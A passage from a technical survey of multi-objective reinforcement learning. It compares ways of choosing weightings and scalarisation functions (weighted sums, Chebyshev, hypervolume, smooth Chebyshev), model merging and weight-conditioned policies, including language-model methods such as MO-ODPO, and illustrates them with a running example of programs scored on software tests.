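Varied weights do not guarantee varied solutions. Suppose a policy can write only A or B, starts out writing each half the time, and is penalised for drifting from that starting point. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy writes A with probability 0.12 at p = 0.4, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.88 at p = 0.6. Of eleven policies trained at evenly spaced values of p from 0 to 1, eight would each write one of the two programs at least 98 percent of the time.

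Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain this by the speed at which the solution moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. For a single choice with such a penalty, the speed is

$$v(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2),$$

where the variance is over the answers that the policy writes at weighting p. The solution moves fastest while the policy is undecided between answers with different trade-offs. Once the policy has settled on one answer, further changes in p hardly matter.

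SURF corrects for the speed. It starts from evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each one part of the way, and measures the distances between neighbouring reward vectors. Adding up these distances shows how far along the front each weight's solution lies. SURF then moves the weights to where it expects the solutions to be equally far apart and continues training from the existing policies. It repeats this until the spacing stops changing much.

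On Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark in which an agent trades the value of treasure against travel time, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times with SURF. SURF also doubled the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. On Fishwood, where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, SURF reduced the gap ratio from 1.75 to 1.12 but did not improve the hypervolume. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. SURF raised the hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03 with the same training budget, but this gain was smaller than the combined spread of the two measurements.

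SURF is worth using when a user will choose from a short list of separately trained policies and the policies from a first round of training bunch together. It adds little computation because each round builds on the last. But the theory and experiments cover only two objectives, and the method assumes that solutions change smoothly with the weight. If the best program switches abruptly, as it does at 0.3 and 0.7 in the four-program example, SURF would concentrate its weights around those two values, where neighbouring programs score almost equally.

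### Choosing weights instead of drawing them

Optimistic linear support chooses each weighting using the solutions found in earlier training runs. In the running example it begins at the extremes, where p = 1 gives A and p = 0 gives B. A and B tie at p = 0.5 with a score of 0.5, and a missing solution could improve on them most there. Training at that weighting produces C, which scores 0.7. C ties with B at p = 0.3 and with A at p = 0.7, and training at those two weightings produces nothing better. After these five runs the convex coverage set is complete and the search can stop, whereas random draws give no sign of when the set is complete.

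The guarantee requires every run to find the best solution for its weighting. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which gave the methods equal training budgets, optimistic linear support reached a hypervolume of 3.69 on Deep Sea Treasure, compared with 1.83 for evenly spaced weights. On a harder task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, it reached 0.35, compared with 0.89 for even spacing. A plausible reason is that an unfinished run puts the next tie in the wrong place. The number of ties to check also grows quickly with the number of components. The method is therefore a good choice when there are two or three components and a reliable solver, but a poor one when the components are dozens of software tests.

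Other methods predict which weightings will be useful. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier prediction-guided approach that keeps an archive of policies and models how further training under each weighting would change the results. It then trains under the weightings predicted to improve hypervolume and spacing the most.

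Their own method also accounts for uncertainty. It divides the weightings into regions and trains one weight-conditioned policy per region. Several simple linear models, each fitted to a different resample of past training results, predict how much training on a given weighting would change each objective. The method favours weightings with a high predicted hypervolume and adds a bonus where the models disagree. This upper confidence bound (UCB) stops the search from ignoring weightings with little data. Shi and colleagues report that the method outperformed several others on simulated robot-control benchmarks.

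Such predictions require regularly evaluating the policy under many weightings, which can be worthwhile when each stage of training takes a lot of compute and there are few objectives. Set-level scoring has much less to gain, because once a grader has produced an answer's reward vector, scoring the answer under another weighting takes only one weighted sum. VPO uses 100 random weightings per update with almost no extra compute. In that setting, choosing a better distribution to draw from probably matters more than choosing individual weights.

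### Adaptive weights in language-model training

Recent language-model work also adjusts rewards during training, but usually to improve one model rather than to cover many trade-offs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, start with weights that a person has chosen. After every training step they test the model on held-out problems and compute ΔHV, the hypervolume that its new results add to the best found so far. They then multiply all rewards in the next step by

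$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}).$$

The multiplier is 0.5 when a step adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. It leaves the ratio between the components unchanged, so it works more like a variable learning rate than a new weighting. It should have almost no effect in standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation when computing advantages and so cancels any factor shared by every score in the group.

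Lu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, using three training algorithms and three weightings. It beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine combinations. In one of these, which used GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 while average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Given the cancellation, that gain is probably due to chance or to a version of GRPO that omits the division. These results hardly justify a validation run after every training step.

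Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use the same multiplier in the first stage of ParetoPO, which trains agents to be accurate with few tool calls. They average the hypervolume gain over several steps because a tool failure or a lucky answer can distort a single measurement. Their proof that this stage eventually reaches every supported solution assumes that training explores the weightings densely. Multiplying a fixed weighted sum does not explore other weightings, so an engineer who wants the guarantee would still have to vary the weights.

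Some adaptive methods change the ratio between components. Lu and colleagues' second method uses each objective's gradient to shift weight towards the objectives that contribute most to overall improvement. Dynamic weight average, an older rule that Chen and colleagues describe, compares each objective's last two training losses and gives more weight to objectives that are improving slowly. Changing the ratio can be worthwhile when an easy reward, such as correct formatting, has reached its maximum and a harder one is lagging, but it still produces one policy with one trade-off.

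## What weighted sums miss and which functions reach it

A weighted sum never ranks program D, with rewards (0.8, 0.3), first, whatever weights are drawn. D can still have a positive advantage in some draws, such as +0.45 at p = 0.9 in the earlier group, but some other program always has a higher one and eventually replaces it. Whether this loss matters depends on whether the user cares about each program or about the average over many.

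### Single programs and averages

Weighted sums can miss the best program for someone who asks for one program and uses it. Suppose the user needs a program that handles at least 30 percent of the edge cases and, beyond that, as many large inputs as possible. D is the best of the four for this user, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

If only averages count, this gap disappears, because a policy that writes A a third of the time and C otherwise beats D on average. A policy can reach any average on the straight line between two programs by randomising between them. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, so it has no dents for a weighted sum to miss.

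The same holds, less obviously, for tasks with many steps. A policy could toss a coin once at the start and then follow one of two strategies, but most algorithms train policies that choose afresh at every step by a fixed rule. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the averages of such policies also form a convex set, at least for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. Researchers had long believed that these averages formed irregular shapes. Because the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal average is best, or tied for best, under some weighted sum.

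A company that generates thousands of scripts a day, and whose costs depend on the total number of failures, loses nothing in principle by using weighted sums. By contrast, *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomous driving as a case where the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) handle tasks with many steps by scoring each run's total reward before averaging. Their method tracks the time and the reward accumulated so far. When a language model is graded once per response, scoring each response with a non-linear function is enough to target individual outcomes.

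### Ties and jumps

Even when only averages count, training on weighted sums rarely finds the mixtures. At p = 0.7, A, C and every mixture of the two score 0.7, so maximising the score does not single out any mixture. At 0.69 the best policy always writes C, and at 0.71 it always writes A, so the mixtures are optimal at only one weighting, which a random draw will almost never hit. With three objectives, all the points on a flat face of the front can tie at a single weighting.

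Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums tend to return only the corners. Most of these algorithms favour deterministic policies, and a tiny error in the weighting is enough to move the best solution to a corner. A weight-conditioned policy is also harder to train, because its network has to learn values that jump at certain weightings.

Their remedy, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds a bonus for randomness to every reward component. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's choice, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Since the weights sum to 1, the policy maximises the usual weighted sum plus this bonus. For a single choice, the best policy writes response y with probability

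$$\pi(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{w \cdot r(y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Each weighting now has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. In the four-program example, α determines how gradually the policy shifts from C to A.

| α | Share of A at p = 0.65 | Share of A at p = 0.70 | Share of A at p = 0.75 | Average score at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | anything from 0% to 100% | 100% | 0.700 |
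| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 99% | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 48% | 0.686 |
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 29% | 0.613 |

With a small α, the policy still almost jumps, while a large α makes it nearly ignore the weighting. The bonus also biases the policy, because it rewards randomness even when the extra options are worse. With α at 0.1 and p at 0.7, the policy writes D 23 percent of the time and averages (0.83, 0.34). A mixture of only A and C with the same result on large inputs would handle 39 percent of the edge cases instead of 34 percent.

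Lu, Herman and Yu tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. Its average weighted score was higher than those of the three methods they compared it with, and its results varied less between runs than those of its closest competitor. On one robot they also varied α from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger values made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped. The tests used only weightings fairly close to equal and measured weighted scores, so they show that the bonus stabilises training but not that it fills gaps in the Pareto front.

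Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) tested that more directly in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They took a task with four states and two actions, small enough to calculate every policy's average exactly, and solved it at 100 evenly spaced weightings. Plain weighted sums returned only the corners of the front. CAPQL returned points between the corners, but the settings that filled the gaps best also gave points furthest from the front.

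### The Chebyshev function

The Chebyshev function can select D itself. It starts from an ideal point z, which has the best value of every component, and measures how far a response falls short of it. The best response is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_y \; \max_i \; w_i\,\big(z_i - r_i(y)\big).$$

With (1, 1) as the ideal point, D falls short by 0.2 on large inputs and 0.7 on edge cases. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 turn these shortfalls into 0.15 and 0.175, and D's score is the larger of the two, 0.175. C scores 0.225, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.75, so D has the lowest and therefore best score.

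This works for any Pareto-optimal response that falls short of the ideal on every component. If each weight is proportional to one divided by the response's shortfall on that component, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Another response could beat it only with a smaller shortfall on every component, which is impossible because the first is Pareto-optimal. For D, these weights are about 0.78 and 0.22.

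The function depends only on the largest weighted shortfall, so it can give two responses the same score even when one dominates the other. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a program with rewards of (0.77, 0.3) scores 0.175, the same as D, although D handles more large inputs.

The order of averaging and scoring matters here too, because it determines whether the same function trains a mixture or D. At the same weights, a policy that writes A 37.5 percent of the time and C otherwise has an average vector of about (0.81, 0.44), whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.14, better than D's 0.175. But if the trainer scores each program separately and then averages the scores, the mixture gets 0.23, which is worse than D.

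Changing the function does not prevent the collapse to a single answer. If p is uniform and the policy never receives it, C has the lowest average score (0.225, compared with 0.37 for D and 0.5 for A and B), so the policy learns to write C every time, as it does with weighted sums.

D may be worth little even with set-level scoring, which can reward it for the draws it wins. Adding D to a set containing A, B and C lowers the average best Chebyshev score only from 0.156 to 0.151. An unsupported solution is more valuable when it fills a wide gap between supported ones.

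### Chebyshev against weighted sums in two small environments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two functions using Q-learning, which estimates a value for every action in every state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policies are deterministic, so they cannot fill gaps by mixing. The researchers trained a separate policy for each weighting and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

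The first environment was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark that trades treasure against time. Its true front has ten solutions, most of them unsupported. With eleven weightings, weighted sums found only the two extremes, and the Chebyshev function found three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a whole set of undominated value vectors and uses no weights, found nine. The methods differed little in hypervolume because the two extremes alone accounted for 97 percent of the true front's hypervolume.

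In theory the Chebyshev function can reach all ten solutions, so finding three is a poor result. One likely reason is that the theory assumes the function compares complete solutions, while this learner applied it to value estimates at each step and left out the rewards already collected. The eleven weightings may also have missed some solutions, and with both functions the learner lost solutions it had found earlier in training.

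The second environment was Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of objects. Weighted sums did better here, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 and three more solutions from the same 64 weightings. Neither function found more than 14 solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not run because its tables would have been too large.

Shah and Jeewa conclude that the field should move away from training one policy per weighting. Their evidence is limited, since they tested one learning algorithm in two environments and the alternative could handle only one of those environments. But the results do show that training may not find a solution even when the function can select it. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build the Chebyshev function into an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network alongside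 a network that estimates values. They pursue the more modest goal of finding policies that no small change can improve on every objective at once.

### Random hypervolume scalarisation

Where the Chebyshev function measures down from an ideal point, Golovin and Zhang (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, measure up from a poor reference point b. They draw a random direction λ, a list of d positive numbers whose squares sum to 1, with all directions equally likely. A response then scores

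$$s_\lambda(r) = \left(\min_i \max\!\left(0, \frac{r_i - b_i}{\lambda_i}\right)\right)^{d}.$$

The part inside the outer brackets is a distance. Starting from b and moving in direction λ, it measures how far one can go before leaving the region that r dominates. For a set of responses Y, the farthest such distance reaches the edge of the region that the whole set dominates. Averaging over directions then gives the size of the region, just as one can calculate an area in polar coordinates:

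$$\mathrm{HV}_b(Y) = c_d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\max_{r \in Y} s_\lambda(r)\Big], \qquad c_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

With two objectives, $c_d$ is π/4. For the four programs and a reference point of (0, 0), the formula gives a hypervolume of 0.52.

As in set-level scoring, the maximum is taken for each random direction before averaging. A trainer who scores sets this way, by their best member under each direction, is therefore training for hypervolume, up to a constant. Golovin and Zhang point out that no function that averages the scores first and then takes the best single solution could recover hypervolume.

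The reference point strongly affects which programs win. The table shows the share of random draws each program wins, where p is uniform for the weighted sum and the Chebyshev function.

| Scoring function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Chebyshev, ideal point (1, 1) | 17% | 23% | 47% | 13% |
| Chebyshev, ideal point (5, 5) | 46% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
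| Hypervolume, reference point (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Hypervolume, reference point (−0.1, −0.1) | 7% | 8% | 63% | 22% |
| Hypervolume, reference point (−1, −1) | 32% | 34% | 25% | 9% |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the specialists A and B never win because each scores zero on one component. Moving the reference point further away makes them win more often. A distant ideal point has a similar effect on the Chebyshev function. An engineer who wants specialists should therefore choose the reference or ideal point as carefully as the distribution of the weights.

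### What the hypervolume guarantees assume

Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, asks how quickly random directions cover a front. Suppose someone draws T directions and finds the best solution for each. With high probability, the hypervolume still missing is at most of order

$$T^{-1/(d+1)}.$$

The proof allows a front of any shape, including one with dents, but assumes that every search finds the exact best solution and that all values lie within fixed bounds above the reference point. Zhang constructs a case where no choice of $T$ solutions can do better than order $T^{-1/(d-1)}$. Random directions therefore come close to the best possible rate when there are many objectives.

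At that rate, halving the bound takes 8 times as many solutions with two objectives, 512 times as many with eight, and more than 8 billion times as many with 32. In Zhang's worst case, even a perfect method would need about 2 billion times as many with 32 objectives. The guarantee is useful for a handful of objectives, but not when each test in a set of, say, 32 software tests is a separate objective.

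Golovin and Zhang consider a different problem, in which the objectives are unknown and each evaluation takes substantial resources. They model each objective as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of an unknown smooth function. At every step they draw a direction, evaluate the input that looks most promising for it, and update the model. If the objectives follow this model and are smooth enough, the missing hypervolume after $T$ steps shrinks at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$.

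With more than three objectives, this rate is faster than Zhang's later limit allows for any method. Zhang explains that the earlier bound describes how quickly the method learns the objectives but leaves out how well a finite number of points can cover the front. His result for a simpler problem with linear objectives includes both terms, and with many objectives the covering term shrinks more slowly.

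Golovin and Zhang also prove a more general result for any optimiser guaranteed to get within ε of the best score. Running the optimiser separately on enough random directions brings the hypervolume within a constant times ε of the maximum, but the number of directions needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$. Of these results, this is the closest to training a separate policy for each draw, but it does not carry over directly because policy-gradient training of a neural network isn't guaranteed to get within ε of the best score.

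In experiments, Golovin and Zhang found the hypervolume function slightly better than weighted sums on standard two-objective test functions, and hard to distinguish from them when the front was nearly convex. On linear problems with 2, 6 and 10 objectives, Zhang found that the advantage became clearer as the number of objectives grew. Weighted sums did reasonably well up to about five objectives. *Top-$k$ Pareto Bandits* (2026), a study of choosing several options at once, adapts the idea for one of its comparison methods, which draws one direction for each place in the set and fills that place with the best remaining option.

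### A smooth version without ties

The smooth Chebyshev function removes the ties by counting every shortfall, with the largest counting most. Kubo and colleagues apply it to a policy's average return vector J:

$$u(J, w) = -\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{d} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - J_i)}{\tau}\right).$$

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Chebyshev function with its sign reversed, so higher is better. When τ is large, it behaves like a weighted sum.

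Kubo and colleagues prove that each weighting with no zeros has exactly one best average vector. Maximising u is equivalent to minimising the sum of exponentials, which curves upwards in every direction. The attainable averages form a convex set, so the sum has only one lowest point on it. Several policies can have the same average, so the best policy need not be unique. Every Pareto-optimal average is also the best under some weighting.

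They also prove that the best average changes continuously with the weighting, as long as every weight stays above some minimum. In the running example with a very small τ, the best policy always writes C at p = 0.5. The share of A rises to 13 percent at p = 0.6, 29 percent at 0.7, 47 percent at 0.8 and 71 percent at 0.9. With a weighted sum, it would jump from none to all at 0.7. The proof rules out jumps but does not guarantee even spacing, because its bound on the rate of change grows very large as τ shrinks.

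These results concern averages, where weighted sums can already reach the whole front through ties. The smooth function helps by picking one point on each tied face. It never picks D in this setting, because mixtures of A and C are better.

To find the best policy for a given weighting, Kubo and colleagues start with a policy that gives every action some probability, then repeat these steps:

1. Calculate the policy's average return vector J.
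2. Differentiate u at J. This gives a temporary weight for each objective, equal to $w_i$ times that objective's share of the sum of exponentials. Objectives with large weighted shortfalls get more weight.
3. Use the temporary weights to turn the reward vector into a single reward.
4. Estimate the long-run value of each action under that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy.
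5. Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of its value divided by the penalty strength, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

For example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and τ at 0.1, if the policy nearly always writes C, the temporary weights put 93 percent on large inputs, which favours A. If it nearly always writes A, they put only 20 percent there, which favours B and C. The process settles at 70 percent on large inputs, where A and C tie and the policy writes A about 44 percent of the time. Without the penalty in step 4, each round would jump to a corner.

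With exact calculations, the gap to the best value of u shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. This theory covers small problems whose values fit in a table. For larger problems, the researchers train a single network that takes a randomly drawn weighting as input, and they must estimate the ideal point from the rewards seen so far. Multiplying that estimate by factors from 0.1 to 5 did not consistently harm the results.

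The comparison covered six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions and two to six objectives, using eight seeds, with two million steps per run. The table gives each method's average rank across the tasks, where 1 is best. Expected utility is the average score over a fixed set of weightings.

| Method | Hypervolume rank | Expected utility rank |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (smooth Chebyshev, penalty relative to previous policy) | 1.75 | 3.12 |
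| Smooth Chebyshev with an ordinary entropy bonus | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The full method had a higher hypervolume than weighted sums on all eight tasks, though on two of them the difference was within the margin of error. Expected utility improved much less consistently, and on three tasks it was lower than with weighted sums. Some of the hypervolume gain also reflects weak baselines. Several different solutions are available on the standard Deep Sea Treasure task, but weighted sums had a spacing of zero between solutions, which suggests that the policy failed to change its behaviour with the weighting.

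CAPQL gives a fairer test of the function itself because it also uses an entropy bonus but combines the objectives with a weighted sum. Replacing that sum with the smooth Chebyshev function improved the average hypervolume rank from 4.12 to 3.00 and left the expected utility rank at 3.50. On eight robot-control tasks, the same change improved the hypervolume rank from 1.75 to 1.25 among three methods that learn a model of the environment. Kubo and colleagues did not run their full update on those tasks because it is hard to keep stable with continuous actions.

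### When the components are pass-or-fail tests

None of these experiments trained a language model, but the formulas show how the functions would score programs on software tests. If each test is a component and the reference point is zero, the hypervolume function gives a program a score of zero unless it passes every test, because one failure makes the minimum zero. The random directions then no longer distinguish between partial solutions.

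The Chebyshev function is more useful here. With an ideal point of all ones, a program's score depends only on the heaviest test it fails. Take the forty-test version of the example, where A passes all twenty large-input tests and C passes 14 tests in each group. Between them they fail 26 different tests, and A wins when the heaviest of these is one of the six that only C fails. This happens in 6 out of 26 draws, or 23 percent, compared with only about 3 percent for uniformly drawn weighted sums. The 23 percent holds for any weight distribution that treats all the tests alike, so the Dirichlet parameter does not need to be very small.

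The Chebyshev function resembles lexicase selection, but the two differ when every program in a group fails the most heavily weighted test. Lexicase selection moves on to the next test, while the Chebyshev function gives every program the same score. Under GRPO, all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from that draw. The smooth version still separates the programs by their other failures, so it is the better choice when some tests are too hard for the current model.

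## Separate policies, or one policy told its weights

Two remedies for the collapse to a single answer are older than set-level scoring. One is to train a separate policy for each weighting, which soon takes too many training runs. The other is to train one policy that takes the weighting as an input, but the policy may learn behaviour that doesn't depend on that input.

### One training run per weighting

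The trainer chooses a list of weightings, either random or evenly spaced, and runs an ordinary method such as GRPO for each one from the same starting model. All the policies then answer the same held-out prompts. The trainer averages each policy's reward vectors and discards any policy whose average is dominated by another's. A user with a particular weighting gets the policy whose average scores highest under it. This may not be the policy trained on the nearest weighting, because training runs sometimes stall.

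Many runs will produce duplicates, and discarding dominated policies still leaves some useless ones. In the four-program example, a run that stalls at D is kept because none of the other three programs dominates it. When users only apply weighted sums, it makes more sense to keep only the policies that score highest under some weighting.

The main problem with training separate policies is the number of runs. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. If each of 32 software tests is an objective, there are about 1.1 billion. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preferences can call for a very different solution, so using a coarser grid is risky.

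### Interpolating between specialists

Rame and colleagues reduce the number of runs to one per reward. They train each specialist from the same pre-trained model, on its own reward only. If specialist i ends up with parameters $\theta_i$, a "rewarded soup" is the network with parameters

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \dots + \lambda_N\theta_N,$$

where the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to 1. To serve a new user, one can set λ equal to the user's weighting, or try several values on validation prompts and keep the best. In their image-captioning experiments both approaches came close to the best available choice. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than any one specialist.

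It is surprising that this works at all, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging two good networks could easily produce a bad one. The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which here means that for every reward k,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The right side is what a user would get on average by picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities λ. So the property guarantees only that merging is no worse than random picking. For a specialist in A and a specialist in B, an equal merge must reach at least (0.5, 0.5), well below C's (0.7, 0.7). Rame and colleagues therefore need a second, stronger hypothesis, that the merged networks are themselves Pareto-optimal.

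Both hypotheses provably hold, approximately, when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with compatible curvature. The quadratic approximation is reasonable if fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. Starting from the same pre-trained model helps to keep the parameters close, and the property fails for networks trained from scratch. A long reinforcement learning run with a weak penalty for drifting might also break it.

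The experiments mostly support the stronger hypothesis. With LLaMA-7B and two reward models for news summaries, the area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for separate runs at many weightings. On Reddit summaries the soup did slightly better, 1.176 against 1.186, and on image captioning the two tied. For a simulated walking robot, one run on equal weights slightly beat the soup. Two training runs therefore produced nearly the whole front, which makes the method very efficient when there are two rewards.

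Later evidence is less favourable to merging. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) merged specialists that had each trained on one reward. The specialists scored highest on their own rewards, but the merged policies gave worse trade-offs than a single policy trained on many weightings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' poor results on rewards they had not trained on. The problem would be worse with software tests, since a specialist trained on only one of 32 tests would be of little use in a merge.

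### The training loop for one conditioned policy

The classic training loop for a conditioned policy has four steps.

1. Draw a weighting at random.
2. Give it to the policy and let the policy act.
3. Store each step together with its full reward vector.
4. Draw fresh weightings, and train on stored steps as if the policy had been acting under those.

The last step works because a reward vector does not depend on the weighting. If an agent collected gold while gold had a high weight, its recorded rewards can also be used to score the same route with a higher weight on diamonds. Combining one stored step with 32 new weightings gives 32 training examples without the agent having to act again.

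Reusing experience like this requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen under a different input, as Q-learning can. GRPO learns from responses sampled from the current policy for a given prompt. If the weighting is in the prompt, changing it afterwards changes the probability of the response, so the update would need a correction. Sampling new responses for each weighting is simpler but takes more computation.

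### Envelope Q-learning

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, the best-known version of this loop. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. Each update moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

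Yang and colleagues replace the single Q-value with a vector, Q(s, a, w), that has one entry per objective. Each entry predicts the return on its objective if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts to suit the weighting w. A single network takes the situation and the weighting as inputs and outputs a vector for every action. The agent takes the action with the highest w · Q(s, a, w), except when it occasionally acts at random to explore.

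An obvious way to update the network is to keep w fixed and look for the best next action under it. This is the scalarised update, and its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, w), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; w \cdot Q(s', a, w),$$

where r is the reward vector and s′ the next situation. The envelope update also searches over the weighting that goes into the network:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, w'), \qquad (a^*, w') = \arg\max_{a,\,v}\; w \cdot Q(s', a, v).$$

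The user's weighting w still does the scoring. But the plans it scores now include those that the network has learned for other weightings.

Suppose an agent builds one of the four programs in several steps. At p = 0.5 it has already learned to aim for C, so the network predicts (0.7, 0.7). At p = 0.6 it still aims for D and predicts (0.8, 0.3). The scalarised update at p = 0.6 uses only the plan for D, which is worth 0.6. The envelope update also evaluates the plan for p = 0.5, which is worth 0.7 at p = 0.6, and therefore uses (0.7, 0.7) as the target. The agent doesn't have to discover C again. It can achieve this value at p = 0.6 because it could always act as though its weighting were 0.5.

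Taking a maximum over more predictions makes it more likely that the chosen one is too high. The method uses double Q-learning, a standard guard against such overestimates. Yang and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, each round of the update multiplies the largest error in weighted score by at most the discount factor γ. Repeating the update therefore leads to the best score for every weighting. The vectors can still differ at ties, such as A and C at p = 0.7.

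In practice, the search covers only the weightings drawn for the current batch. Training also needs a loss that changes over time, because the best solution jumps from one vector to another as the weights change. The loss starts as the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, then gradually shifts to the difference between their weighted scores, which determine the agent's choices.

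Yang and colleagues compared the two updates on four tasks, with five runs each. The coverage ratio in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the true convex coverage set that the agent found and the share of the agent's solutions that belong to that set.

| Task | Objectives | Measure | Scalarised update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | Coverage ratio | 0.989 | 0.994 |
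| Fruit tree with 64 leaves | 6 | Coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | 2 | Average weighted score | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 5 | Average weighted score | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The fruit tree is the most informative task because each of its 64 leaves holds a different mix of six nutrients and is the best choice for some weighting, so the agent has to learn a separate route to each. Both updates did worse with 128 leaves, but the envelope update stayed ahead. The Super Mario gain is large but noisy, with standard deviations of 78 and 147. The scalarised baseline also used one conditioned network and relearned from stored experience, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the envelope update.

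A policy that covers the weightings can also help to find out which weighting a user has. Yang and colleagues froze the trained agent, gave it only a single score per episode and searched for the weighting that earned the highest score. In the fruit tree task, 15 episodes were enough to put at least three quarters of the weight on the right nutrient in each of six tests. In Super Mario, which was harder, the right objective had the largest weight in three of five tests after 100 episodes.

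Envelope Q-learning is now mostly of historical interest. Its update takes a maximum over a list of actions, which suits games better than robot control or long texts. Later methods changed what the conditioned policy optimises. CAPQL, for example, added a bonus for randomness. Kubo and colleagues compared six methods in 2026, and none had a clear lead on expected utility, the kind of score that envelope Q-learning maximises. They did not include envelope Q-learning, so their comparison doesn't show how much the field has improved on it.

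### Weights in the prompt

A language model can receive its weighting as text or through its parameters. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers both methods. During training, it draws a weighting, applies it to the model and rewards the response under the same weighting. In the parameter version, the model has a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and mixes the copies according to the weighting. According to Gupta and colleagues, supplying the weighting both ways at once can make the model respond better to it, but mixing parameters separately for every user makes the model harder to serve.

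Their own method, MO-ODPO, uses only the prompt. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For each prompt x, MO-ODPO draws a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds it to one decimal place and writes it in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The current model writes two responses to this extended prompt x′. Reward models score both on every objective, without seeing the weighting, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner y⁺. The loss is

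$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x')}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, π₀ the starting model and β controls how far the policy may drift from it.

The weights can change which response in a pair wins. C beats A at p = 0.6, but A beats C at p = 0.8. Without the weights in the prompt, these opposite training signals would partly cancel, but with them the model can learn both preferences. If one response is better on every objective, it wins under every weighting, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The method therefore needs objectives that conflict, and Gupta and colleagues chose two tasks where they do. One trades off helpfulness against harmlessness in a chat assistant. The other trades off the quality of a summary, which favours detail, against its factual consistency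 with the source, which favours brevity.

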